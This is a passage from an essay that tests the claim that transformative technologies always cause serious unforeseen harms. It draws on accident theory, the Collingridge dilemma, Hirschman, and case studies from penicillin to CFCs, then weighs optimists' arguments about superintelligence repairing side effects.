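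Useful technologies also cause problems because nature can absorb a small amount of something but not a large amount. One car does not produce smog over Los Angeles, but millions do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that nearly all the most difficult environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists discovered a new way that something already in wide use could do harm. For example, chlorofluorocarbons were already common refrigerants when scientists discovered that they could damage the ozone layer.

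The reason that is hardest to fix is that the person who benefits is often not the person who is harmed. For example, a device might be worth $10 to its buyer and do $20 of damage, spread evenly over a million people. The buyer's own share of the damage is a fraction of a cent, so buying the device makes sense for each person. But if all million people buy one, each gains $10 and suffers $20 of damage, so everyone is worse off even though nobody was mistaken about the facts. They could agree not to buy the device, but each person would gain by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it.

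### Accidents in complex systems

In 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow was asked to write a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which about half of the reactor core melted. He had studied power in organisations, but decided that something else had caused this accident. He set out a general theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

The theory concerns systems with two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that there is no time to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand why it failed. Nuclear plants are both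 complex and tightly coupled. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow explains that the Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Designers miss some dangerous combinations of failures because there are too many to test. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might fail together and about 166 million groups of three, though most of these combinations are harmless. A safety device removes some dangers, but it also adds a part that can interact with the other thousand. Perrow therefore called accidents caused by such combinations "normal", meaning that they are an unavoidable property of the system, even if they are rare.

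System accidents are rare, which matters a great deal for the side-effects argument. Perrow classed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes rather than true system accidents. He also pointed out that hundreds of equally dangerous chemical plants had run for decades without another disaster on Bhopal's scale, because a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong at once. Most risky systems have become simpler or more loosely coupled over time. A rival school, high-reliability theory, holds that organisations can prevent accidents through training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear-weapons system and found that Perrow's fitted better.

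The record of civilian nuclear power supports the optimists more than Perrow's early readers might have expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths from radiation at zero for Three Mile Island and about 4,000 for Chernobyl. Harm that builds up gradually from widespread use can be much worse than the accidents people dread. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone in normal operation.

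### The Collingridge dilemma

These harms matter largely because people often can't correct them as soon as they appear. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

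A technology becomes hard to control because society adjusts to it. Once a city has grown up around cars, its residents need them to get to work, and carmakers and their employees will fight restrictions. Forecasts can also entrench a technology. Collingridge described planners who built extra power stations in case demand grew. Consumers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which seemed to prove the planners right.

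The size of the problem depends on how quickly use grows compared with how quickly harm becomes visible. If a harm takes five years to appear and the number of users doubles every year, the technology has 32 times as many users by the time anyone notices. If the number doubles every six months, it has 1,024 times as many. When adoption is slower, society has much less to undo after the same five years.

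Collingridge thought control was still possible and recommended technologies that are easy to correct, which usually means small units, low fixed costs and several alternatives kept open. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against the four decades that followed and finds it real but often manageable. Many new technologies cause familiar kinds of harm. A new kind of engine may be unexpected, but its exhaust still contains pollutants that chemists understand and regulators know how to limit. Regulators usually lag behind ("We put millions of dirty cars on the road first") and then catch up. The article adds that this works only if nature can tolerate the delay, so it fails when the damage is sudden or irreversible.

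### Which causes would survive a superintelligent designer

A superintelligence should make problems caused by ignorance less common. It could check far more combinations of failures than the engineers Perrow wrote about, notice resistance while it was still below 1%, and perhaps work out from chemistry alone that a refrigerant would damage the ozone layer. It should also be less prone to the error Merton described of repeating whatever worked last time.

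A superintelligence would still be unable to predict some things. Small differences in the weather today produce large differences in a few weeks, and no realistic measurement is precise enough to forecast that far ahead in detail. A harm that takes twenty years to develop in the human body may take twenty years to observe, unless the superintelligence can simulate bodies very accurately. It would also probably build things far more complex than anything we build, so its abilities might outgrow its understanding, as van der Leeuw thinks ours have.

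Rebound can occur even when someone predicts it. A superintelligence might correctly predict that doubling a machine's efficiency would raise energy use by 41%, but people would still buy the machine and use it more. The designer could remove much of the harm by making the energy cleaner, or could restrict how people used the machine, which many of them would consider a new harm.

It is harder to say whether a superintelligence could prevent problems caused by adaptation. Intelligence is a huge advantage against microbes. If one bacterium in a million resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one in a trillion resists both. Humans have already eradicated smallpox, and a superintelligence might eradicate many other diseases before they could evolve a defence. But this advantage depends on being much cleverer than the opponent. If criminals or hostile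 states have AI systems as good as the defenders', both sides will improve and keep adapting to each other.

Conflicting interests may be the hardest cause to remove. The buyers of the $10 device already know everything relevant, so more information would not help. A superintelligence could help by designing a harmless substitute, or by finding an agreement that everyone would accept and an easy way to enforce it. That would solve many such problems, perhaps most, but not disputes in which one group gains from another's loss and does not want to stop. Production pressure is a similar conflict within a single company. Perrow noted that competition pushes firms to run plants hotter, faster and bigger, and a firm with a safer design can always use the extra safety margin to run it harder.

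Greater intelligence would therefore address only half of Collingridge's dilemma. It should help people foresee many side effects that they would otherwise miss, but those who profited from a technology would still resist changing it. This weakens the case for expecting the worst harm to be a complete surprise, and leaves critics with a stronger case for expecting serious problems of some kind.

### Hirschman's objection

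The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people used arguments based on mechanisms like these far too readily. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he identified three stock objections to reform. *Perversity* is the claim that a reform will worsen what it is meant to improve, *futility* that it will change nothing, and *jeopardy* that it will endanger an earlier achievement. Opponents of the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state all made such claims, often in nearly the same words.

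Critics of technology also make perversity arguments, such as Ellul's statement that the secondary effects of every technique are worse than doing without it, and futility arguments, such as Newitz's remark that penicillin left us "just as vulnerable to disease." The side-effects argument is more moderate than either, because it requires only that new problems appear.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist but doubted that they are nearly as common as people claim. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture that became part of the book, gives several reasons. Some unintended consequences are welcome and get little attention because they don't need fixing. Some policies have hardly any unintended consequences, since people are unlikely to blind themselves to claim a disability benefit. When a side effect does work against a policy's purpose, it usually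 cancels only part of the gain. Seatbelts may make some drivers careless, but they are quite unlikely to increase the total number of fatal accidents.

The claim that a technology "will backfire" can be true, but because it is popular with people who dislike change, it deserves little weight until somebody names a mechanism that can be checked. A prediction that an efficient engine will increase fuel use implies an elasticity above one, which economists can try to measure. Anyone who predicts resistance should be able to point to an organism that breeds, varies and benefits from surviving the treatment. Hirschman checked a claim of this kind himself. Colombian commentators on the left and right agreed that a 1936 land reform had only caused landowners to evict their tenants, but when he went through the record, he found that the law had achieved various useful things.

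Hirschman thought perverse effects would be uncommon where people make policy in small, repeated steps, because each decision can take account of what happened after the last one. This condition matters more for a singularity than for land reform, because a sudden transition to advanced AI, unlike a slow one, might not leave enough time between steps to find out what had gone wrong.

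## What happened with past transformative technologies

Newitz's case against a technological utopia rests on penicillin and industrial machinery. Both did serious harm, but Newitz gives no figures for it and is often wrong about who foresaw it. This section compares them with leaded petrol, the refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), farming and smallpox vaccination. For each technology, it covers what people gained, what went wrong, who predicted the harm and when, how long the repair took, and whether the harm could be undone. Six famous cases are not enough to estimate reliably how often transformative technologies have unforeseen side effects, but they are enough to test the claim that this always happens.

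### Penicillin

Infectious disease killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900. In a 1999 paper, the epidemiologist Gregory Armstrong and colleagues found that this rate then fell by 2.8% a year until 1937, before most patients could get an effective drug. Cleaner water and better housing probably caused much of that decline. Over the next fifteen years, doctors began using sulphonamides, then penicillin and its early successors, and the rate fell by 8.2% a year, from 283 to 75, before reaching 36 by 1980.

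Nobody has a good count of the lives penicillin saved, but these figures allow a rough guess. If the American death rate had kept falling at its old pace, it would have been about 185 per 100,000 in 1952 instead of 75. In a country of 157 million people, the difference comes to about 170,000 deaths that year. This overstates penicillin's effect, since other drugs also helped, but it covers only one country in one year. The worldwide total over eighty years is almost certainly in the tens of millions.

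Resistance has undone some of the benefit of antibiotics. The most thorough estimate of the harm is *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which draws on 520 million records and uses statistical models to fill in countries that have no data. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, a review of possible new treatments, gives the totals for 2021 as 4.71 million deaths associated with resistance, including 1.14 million attributable to it. A death is *associated* with resistance if a resistant infection contributed to it, whether or not working drugs would have helped. It is *attributable* if the patient would have survived the same infection had the usual drugs worked.

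These numbers are terrible, but they do not support Newitz's statement in io9 that penicillin left us "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long term. Infections, resistant or not, killed about 13.7 million people worldwide in 2019, or roughly 178 per 100,000. That is less than a quarter of the American rate in 1900, even though most of the world is still poorer than the United States. The American rate did rise after 1980, to 63 in 1995, but largely because of AIDS, a viral disease that penicillin cannot treat.

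Counting all the attributable deaths as harm done by penicillin is also a little odd, because most of these patients would have been in the same position if no one had discovered it. Resistance mainly takes away a benefit, so if every antibiotic failed tomorrow, we would be roughly back in the 1930s, but with better vaccines and sewers. The main qualification is that surgeons and cancer doctors now routinely give treatments that would be reckless without antibiotics, so a total failure would put those patients at risk too.

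The forecasts are less certain than the counts. The same review cites a projected 69.6% rise in deaths between 2022 and 2050, to about 1.9 million attributable deaths a year. It also repeats a much older projection of 10 million. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, doubted the usefulness of modelling the future from such unreliable estimates of the present. *Childhood sepsis burden* projects that child deaths from resistant sepsis, by contrast, will keep falling until 2050, though with wide uncertainty.

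Penicillin resistance was a foreseen side effect. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945), who discovered the drug, said it was "not difficult to make microbes resistant" in the laboratory by giving them doses too weak to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He illustrated his advice, "If you use penicillin, use enough," with a hypothetical Mr. X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. His streptococci survive and become resistant, he infects his wife, and she dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works.

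Fleming was right about the harm but only partly right about the cause, because heavy use also breeds resistance. He may have known this. Bill Frankland, a former student of his, told Imperial College London that he remembered a 1936 lecture in which Fleming predicted that doctors would overuse penicillin. Frankland was 106 when he gave the interview, so his memory is weak evidence for Fleming's wording. But the 1945 warning is in print, and Fleming gave it when civilians had only just begun to get penicillin.

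Fleming's warning about penicillin resistance came true almost immediately. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcal infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Chemists improved the molecule, as Fleming had hoped, and in 1959 they introduced methicillin, which killed the resistant strains. Doctors found staphylococci resistant to methicillin about two years later.

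Farmers then made the problem worse by feeding antibiotics to healthy animals. In the late 1960s Britain's Swann Committee, an expert group, anticipated many of the difficulties this would cause. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a 2001 study of hazards that governments were slow to act on, officials later weakened the committee's conclusions, and researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s. The problem is still growing eighty years after Fleming's lecture.

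### Industrialisation

British industry made the country richer for about two generations before it raised its workers' wages much. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its starting level and real wages to 2.5 times, so wages had nearly caught up by 1900.

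Allen named this period of flat wages "Engels' pause" because Engels wrote his book on the English working class just as it was ending. Other historians dispute its length. Gregory Clark, who built his own series of wages and prices, thinks workers began to benefit sooner.

Wages don't measure living conditions in the towns. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in large provincial towns fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, when the figure for England and Wales was about 41. Life expectancy in these towns did not clearly exceed its 1820s level until the 1870s, by which time many of them had begun to build sewers and pipe in clean water. British life expectancy is now about 81, and it is hard to see how the country could have reached that without industrialising.

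The diarist John Evelyn published a pamphlet against London's coal smoke in 1661 and proposed moving the worst trades out of the city. So Newitz's claim that people of the industrial age "didn't even know about" the damage its by-products would do is wrong about smoke. Parliament did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1956, after a smog had killed thousands of Londoners in 1952.

Newitz also says Adam Smith could never have imagined how industry would destroy lives. But Smith wrote in 1776 that a man who spends his days repeating a few simple operations becomes about as stupid and ignorant as a person can be, and he wanted the state to pay for schooling to prevent it. David Ricardo, another founder of economics, had assumed that machinery would benefit everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book admitting that it could hurt workers.

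Newitz is right about the climate. Nobody in 1780 knew that burning coal could warm the planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked it out in 1896, calculating that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by five or six degrees Celsius, but he expected the warmth to be pleasant. The world has since warmed by more than 1°C, and some of the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the air for many centuries.

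The harm from burning fossil fuels was unforeseen when the technology spread. But people have released more than half of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, when governments already knew about the problem, so most of the damage was foreseen and ignored.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

The American engineer Thomas Midgley developed both leaded petrol and CFCs for General Motors within about ten years. Doctors predicted the harm from leaded petrol almost at once, but nobody predicted the harm from CFCs for more than forty years.

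Adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful ones. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after lead poisoning made them delirious. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the sequel to the 2001 study, has a chapter on leaded petrol with "makes the mind give way" in its title.

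Leaded petrol harmed the public more slowly. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the petrol before the government noticed the danger. Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The lead industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

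The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. The phase-out worked well in the United States, where the average level of lead in people's blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. But it came too late for people who had breathed the fumes as children. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. The benefit of adding lead to petrol was also smaller than it looks, because ethanol prevents knocking too, as Midgley had shown.

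An assessor in 1930, by contrast, would have found almost nothing to worry about in CFCs. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs did not burn, poison anyone or react with much. That stability made them dangerous, because it let them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Two chemists proposed this in 1974. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and the European Environment Agency calls the discovery "essentially serendipitous" because it came from general research with another purpose.

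Governments then quickly adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals, in 1987. Countries have now eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, cites recovery dates from a 2022 scientific assessment. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2045 over the Arctic, 2066 over the Antarctic (81 years after the hole was discovered) and 2040 over the rest of the world.

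According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the next full report is due at the end of this year. A single year's ozone hole proves little, as the last two seasons show. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, as WMO (2026) reported in September, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes the 2026 result to unusual winds around the pole. That hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres during its peak season, and could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level.

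The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% of them would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions of these chemicals could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

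The repair also had a side effect, because manufacturers eventually replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries agreed to cut HFCs only in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. At a meeting in November 2026, governments were still trying to explain why the air contains more of one of these gases, HFC-23, than countries report emitting. As with Van der Leeuw's Dutch farmers, solving one problem created another, but each of these problems is smaller than the one before, which was not true of the sinking fields.

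### Farming

Farming is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a useful technology soon makes its users better off. People in the Middle East began farming about 11,000 years ago. In many places, the skeletons of early farmers show more tooth decay and signs of poor nutrition than those of the foragers before them. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared bones with ancient DNA and found that Europe's first farmers were about 4 cm shorter than expected from their genes. Many ordinary farmers may have been no healthier than foragers until the last two centuries.

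Early farmers could not simply go back to hunting and gathering. Farming feeds many more people than foraging on the same area of land, so once the population had grown, giving it up would have meant famine. There is no record of anyone predicting this, and probably no one could have, since the change took many generations.

### Smallpox vaccination

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and it killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infecting someone with cowpox, a mild disease, protected them from smallpox. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

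Smallpox vaccination had side effects. It killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. In the nineteenth century, doctors often took material from one child's arm to vaccinate the next, and sometimes passed on syphilis. They solved that problem within a few decades by growing the vaccine on calves. The end of smallpox vaccination has also left younger people with less protection against mpox, a related and usually milder disease.

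These harms were serious for the people who suffered them. But if everyone alive in 1977, about 4.2 billion people, had received a vaccine that killed two in a million, it would have killed about 8,400 people. Smallpox killed about that many every day in an average year of the century, so it isn't reasonable to say that the vaccine replaced one serious problem with another.

Jenner's critics predicted the wrong harm. They warned that patients would catch diseases from cows, and a famous cartoon of 1802 shows small cows bursting out of people's arms and faces. Vaccination did spread syphilis, but the infection came from other people.

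### The cases side by side

Repair time runs from when the side effect appeared until people had largely solved or contained it.

| Technology | Main gain | Main harm | Who foresaw it before wide use? | Repair time | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Food for many more people | Poorer health for individual farmers | Nobody on record | Thousands of years | Not without famine |
| Smallpox vaccination | End of smallpox | Rare deaths; some syphilis | Critics, but they named the wrong diseases | Decades for syphilis | Not for those who died |
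| Industrialisation: towns and wages | Far higher incomes and longer lives | Smoke, early death, flat wages | Evelyn on smoke, 1661; Smith on dull work, 1776 | About 60 years for wages; until the 1950s or later for smoke | Yes for towns, not for those who died |
| Industrialisation: climate | Cheap energy | More than 1°C of warming so far | Nobody; Arrhenius came in 1896 | Unfinished | Only over centuries |
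| Leaded petrol | More powerful engines | Brain damage | Henderson, 1925 | Nearly 100 years | Blood levels yes, lost ability mostly no |
| CFCs | Safe refrigeration | Thinner ozone layer | Nobody until 1974 | About 15 years to contain, 80 to reverse | Yes, slowly |
| Penicillin | Tens of millions of lives | Resistant bacteria | Fleming, 1945 | Unfinished after 80 years | Partly |

### Warnings that nobody acted on

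The broadest evidence on ignored warnings comes from the two European Environment Agency volumes. The 14 case studies in the 2001 volume record when the first credible warning came and when somebody acted on it. In many cases the gap was decades, and in some it was over a century. For example, inspectors had warned about asbestos by 1898, and researchers could have monitored workers' health at the time, but nobody did so systematically.

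The European Environment Agency distinguishes *institutional* ignorance, where somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not, from *societal* ignorance, where nobody has it. The agency considers societal ignorance much harder to overcome, because overcoming it takes research rather than better communication. The agency's examples of complete surprise include the ozone hole and diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women and that later harmed their children.

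Some ignorance fits neither label well, because people could have found out and chose not to look. Vets in Britain identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. The government's early position relied on the assumption that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but researchers did not start to test this until 1989, and they eventually found that cows did pass it on. Throughout, officials cited the lack of evidence of harm, although hardly anyone was collecting such evidence.

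Even a side effect that nobody foresees can come with a warning sign. Nobody knew what CFCs would do to ozone, but chemists knew that the molecules were new, would last a long time and would spread everywhere. They could have worked out from this that any problem would take many years to go away. The agency suggests treating persistence itself as a warning, which would have given people in 1930 a reason to keep looking for harm even though they didn't know what kind to look for.

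### How many warnings were false?

A record of ignored warnings proves little without a record of warnings that turned out to be wrong. The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), written for the 2013 volume, collects 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

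To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later science must have shown with high confidence that the risk was not there. Only four cases passed:

- the American decision in 1977 to put warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- the reluctance of American regulators to allow food irradiation, which kills germs
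- the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- the 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and about another third were still undecided. Most of the rest were scares that had never led to regulation.

The count of four is less impressive than it sounds. Only two of the four cases concern a technology's side effects, since swine flu and corn blight are natural diseases. The definition also excludes false warnings that regulators ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but no authority restricted the vaccine. Excluding such warnings is reasonable in a study of regulators, but an estimate of how often predictions of harm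 come true has to count them as misses.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes the more basic objection that the 2007 study labelled highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms.

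The share of cases that were real depends heavily on the undecided ones, which make up about 29 of the 88. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner settled as either real or false, about 29 of 33, or 88%, were real. If all the undecided ones proved harmless, the share would drop to 29 of 62, or 47%. Some probably will, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, which was one of the undecided cases.

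### Why collections of disasters mislead

In every case study in the 2001 volume, there was an early warning and nobody took preventive action. Studying such cases is a sensible way to learn how institutions fail, but it provides little evidence of how often technologies cause harm or how often warnings are right.

Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 1,000 new technologies turn out to be seriously harmful, and that experts warned about 80 of these and about 300 of the 900 harmless ones. An editor who collects ignored warnings about real harm can fill a book with up to 80 cases, and the experts will be right in every one. But only 80 of the 380 warnings came true, so when a regulator hears a new warning, the chance that it will come true is about 21%. The book will also leave out the 20 harmful technologies that nobody warned about, which are the ones that matter for Newitz's claim that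 the worst problems come as a surprise.

Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases have the opposite bias, because critics of regulation nominated them as false alarms. If the labels are right, a third of them were real risks after all, which is rather striking. But neither collection is a random sample, and combining them would not produce one.

The six cases in the table have a similar flaw. Most are included because they are famous, and three of the six are famous mainly for the harm they caused.

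### Always, unforeseen, and on balance

Transformative technologies do not always have serious side effects. Smallpox vaccination transformed human life, and its side effects were tiny compared with its benefits. The other five technologies caused serious problems that lasted for decades or longer, but this list leans towards disasters. Smallpox vaccination was also a narrow technology that did one job and then became unnecessary, while farming and industrialisation changed almost everything people did, and both caused serious problems. A critic could reasonably say that advanced AI will be more like farming and industrialisation.

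The five harmful technologies caused seven main harms: poorer health among farmers, foul towns, flat wages, a warmer climate, lead poisoning, ozone loss and resistance. These harms were more often ignored than unforeseen. People had predicted lead poisoning, resistance and coal smoke before the technology spread, and at least the risk to workers' livelihoods while it was spreading. The real surprises were farmers' poorer health, the warmer climate and ozone loss. Of these three, people acted fairly promptly only on ozone loss once they understood it.

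Still, the three surprises were among the most far-reaching effects. Two affected the whole planet, and the third affected most people who lived in the last several thousand years. This partly supports Newitz's idea that the worst problems are the unexpected ones, though lead and resistance, which were predicted, have also killed a great many people. Hindsight also makes predictions look more reliable than they were. We remember Henderson because he was right about lead, but an official in 1925 would have had to tell him apart from the likes of those who had expected cows to burst out of vaccinated people.

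The benefits outweighed the harms in most cases, but not all. Penicillin and vaccination did far more good than harm, even counting every death they caused. CFCs probably did too, because the world stopped using them in time. Leaded petrol almost certainly did more harm than good, since a safer additive was available and the damage to children's brains was so widespread. Industrialisation looked bad to a mill worker in 1835 but looks very good today, although the full harm from climate change is yet to come. Whether farming was a net gain depends on what one counts. It made the average person worse off for a very long time, but it also allowed billions of people to exist who otherwise would not have, and philosophers disagree about how much that is worth.

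## The reply that progress outweighs and repairs its side effects

Optimists about technology mostly accept the record of side effects that critics cite. Some reply that the gains have outweighed the harms and will keep growing. Others reply that people can solve the problems technology causes, and that a superintelligence would help them do so faster. A person can believe both without expecting serious problems to disappear.

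### Kelly's small surplus

Kevin Kelly helped launch the technology magazine Wired in 1993 and has written enthusiastically about technology ever since. But Kelly (2014), in *The Technium*, accepts nearly all of the critics' argument. He thinks a new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, that past technologies caused most of our present problems, and that present ones will cause most of our future problems. He rejects utopia and calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects each year to be better than the last "but not by very much".

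His case depends on the word "almost". If the surplus of good over harm improves things by 1% a year, compounded, they will be about 2.7 times as good after a century and 7.3 times as good after two. Few people would notice a 1% gain in a year, especially if the news was bad, so people may underrate progress while living through it.

But the result is very sensitive to the size of the harms. Suppose that each year new technology brings benefits worth 10% of the present total and harms worth 9%. The total then grows 2.7-fold in a century. If the harms are worth 10%, the total stays the same, and if they are worth 11%, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its starting value. So two people who agree about the benefits but differ by two percentage points about the harms could disagree about whether their descendants will be much better or much worse off. Telling these cases apart would require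 very precise measurement, and Kelly offers his 1% only as an illustration.

Income is easier to measure. The economist Jones (2026) points out in *AI与我们的经济未来* that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a nearly twentyfold increase. But output is not the same as Kelly's surplus. When a factory poisons a river, output includes both the factory's goods and any cleanup the town pays for, but leaves out the damage if nobody cleans it up.

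Kelly argues that technology does slightly more good than harm because it gives people new choices. People could use a stone hammer to build a shelter or to kill someone, so it increased their power to do both good and harm. But it also gave them a choice they hadn't had before, and Kelly regards that choice as a good in itself. He thinks most people agree with him in practice, since they keep leaving the countryside for cities that offer more options, and very few go back.

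A new option can still leave everyone worse off. Everybody lost by buying the $10 device in the earlier example, though they were free to refuse it. Children who breathed the exhaust from leaded petrol gained no choice. People sometimes stick with a technology because they are trapped, as early farmers were. Options are often valuable, especially to someone who has few, but their number doesn't measure how well people's lives are going.

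### Why adding up benefits and harms is contested

Adding up welfare instead is also difficult, partly because it requires a common scale. Economists often value a harm by what people would pay to avoid it. Poor people can pay less, so the same smoke counts as less harm in a poor district than in a rich one.

The people who gain from a technology are also often not the people who lose. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up gains and losses across a society treats its members as if they were one person, who can reasonably accept pain today for pleasure tomorrow. This objection is strong for leaded petrol, which benefited carmakers and drivers but did much of its damage to children. It is much weaker for smallpox vaccination, because nearly everyone who took the small risk also got the much larger protection.

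People can even disagree about whether something is a benefit. Amodei hopes that AI will give people full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom". The philosopher Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, sees this as a step towards replacing humanity with a "posthuman" successor, and considers the talk of curing diseases a marketing strategy. Torres may well be wrong about Amodei's motives, but Torres would still count as a harm what Amodei counts as a benefit, and better data would not settle the disagreement.

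### Deutsch: inevitable and soluble

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposes carving "Problems are inevitable" and "Problems are soluble" in stone. His argument does not rely on benefits outweighing harms.

Deutsch thinks problems are inevitable because our knowledge will always be incomplete and every solution puts us in a new situation with problems of its own. But he also argues that problems can be solved. If no law of nature forbids a change that people want to make to the physical world, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, then the only thing that can stop them is not knowing how. (If something else stopped them every time, that regularity would itself be a law of nature.) He concludes that all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge.

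He therefore agrees with Newitz that new problems will keep coming and that we can't foresee many of them, since predicting what people will discover would require knowing it already. But he draws the opposite lesson, that if the worst problems are surprises, a society can't prepare by listing them and needs the wealth and general scientific ability to deal with whatever turns up. The ozone hole, which scientists found by luck, fits this argument fairly well.

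However, a solvable problem may go unsolved for a long time, and it may kill the people who would have solved it. Deutsch accepts this, and thinks many past societies collapsed because they did not create the necessary knowledge in time. His argument shows that solutions exist, but not how long they take to find or what happens to people in the meantime.

### The repair argument

Kurzweil and Amodei expect superintelligence to shorten the wait for remedies. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used computer viruses as an encouraging example. People had feared viruses would overwhelm the networks they infected, but programmers improved defences quickly enough to keep the damage tolerable.

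Amodei applies the idea mainly to existing problems, above all disease. He also expects AI to improve clean energy and carbon removal, which would help repair the largest side effect of industrialisation. He has since made some bolder predictions. In one recent video that Torres quotes, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in "less than a decade". In another, he said it might take five, ten or fifteen years and that he didn't know exactly.

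Neither of them sets the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Serious side effects come mostly from ignorance, and they last because research is slow.
2. A superintelligence would know much more than people do and would do research much faster.
3. So it would prevent many side effects and quickly discover how to fix the others.
4. Once somebody has discovered a fix, people soon put it to use.
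5. So a superintelligence would repair problems faster than new ones appeared.

Whether the starting point is plausible depends on what "ignorance" means. If it means lacking scientific knowledge, leaded petrol is a counterexample, because experts knew about both the danger and a safer additive almost from the start. Deutsch could answer that people lacked a different kind of knowledge, of how to build institutions that can stand up to an industry. That is a fair answer, but it stretches "knowledge" to include politics and morality. This wider meaning makes it more plausible that ignorance causes most harm, but less plausible that a superintelligence would cure that ignorance. A machine that could quickly discover a safer fuel additive might still not persuade a government to require it. Showing that a superintelligence would supply scientific knowledge therefore doesn't show that it would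 prevent harms caused by ignorance in the wider sense.

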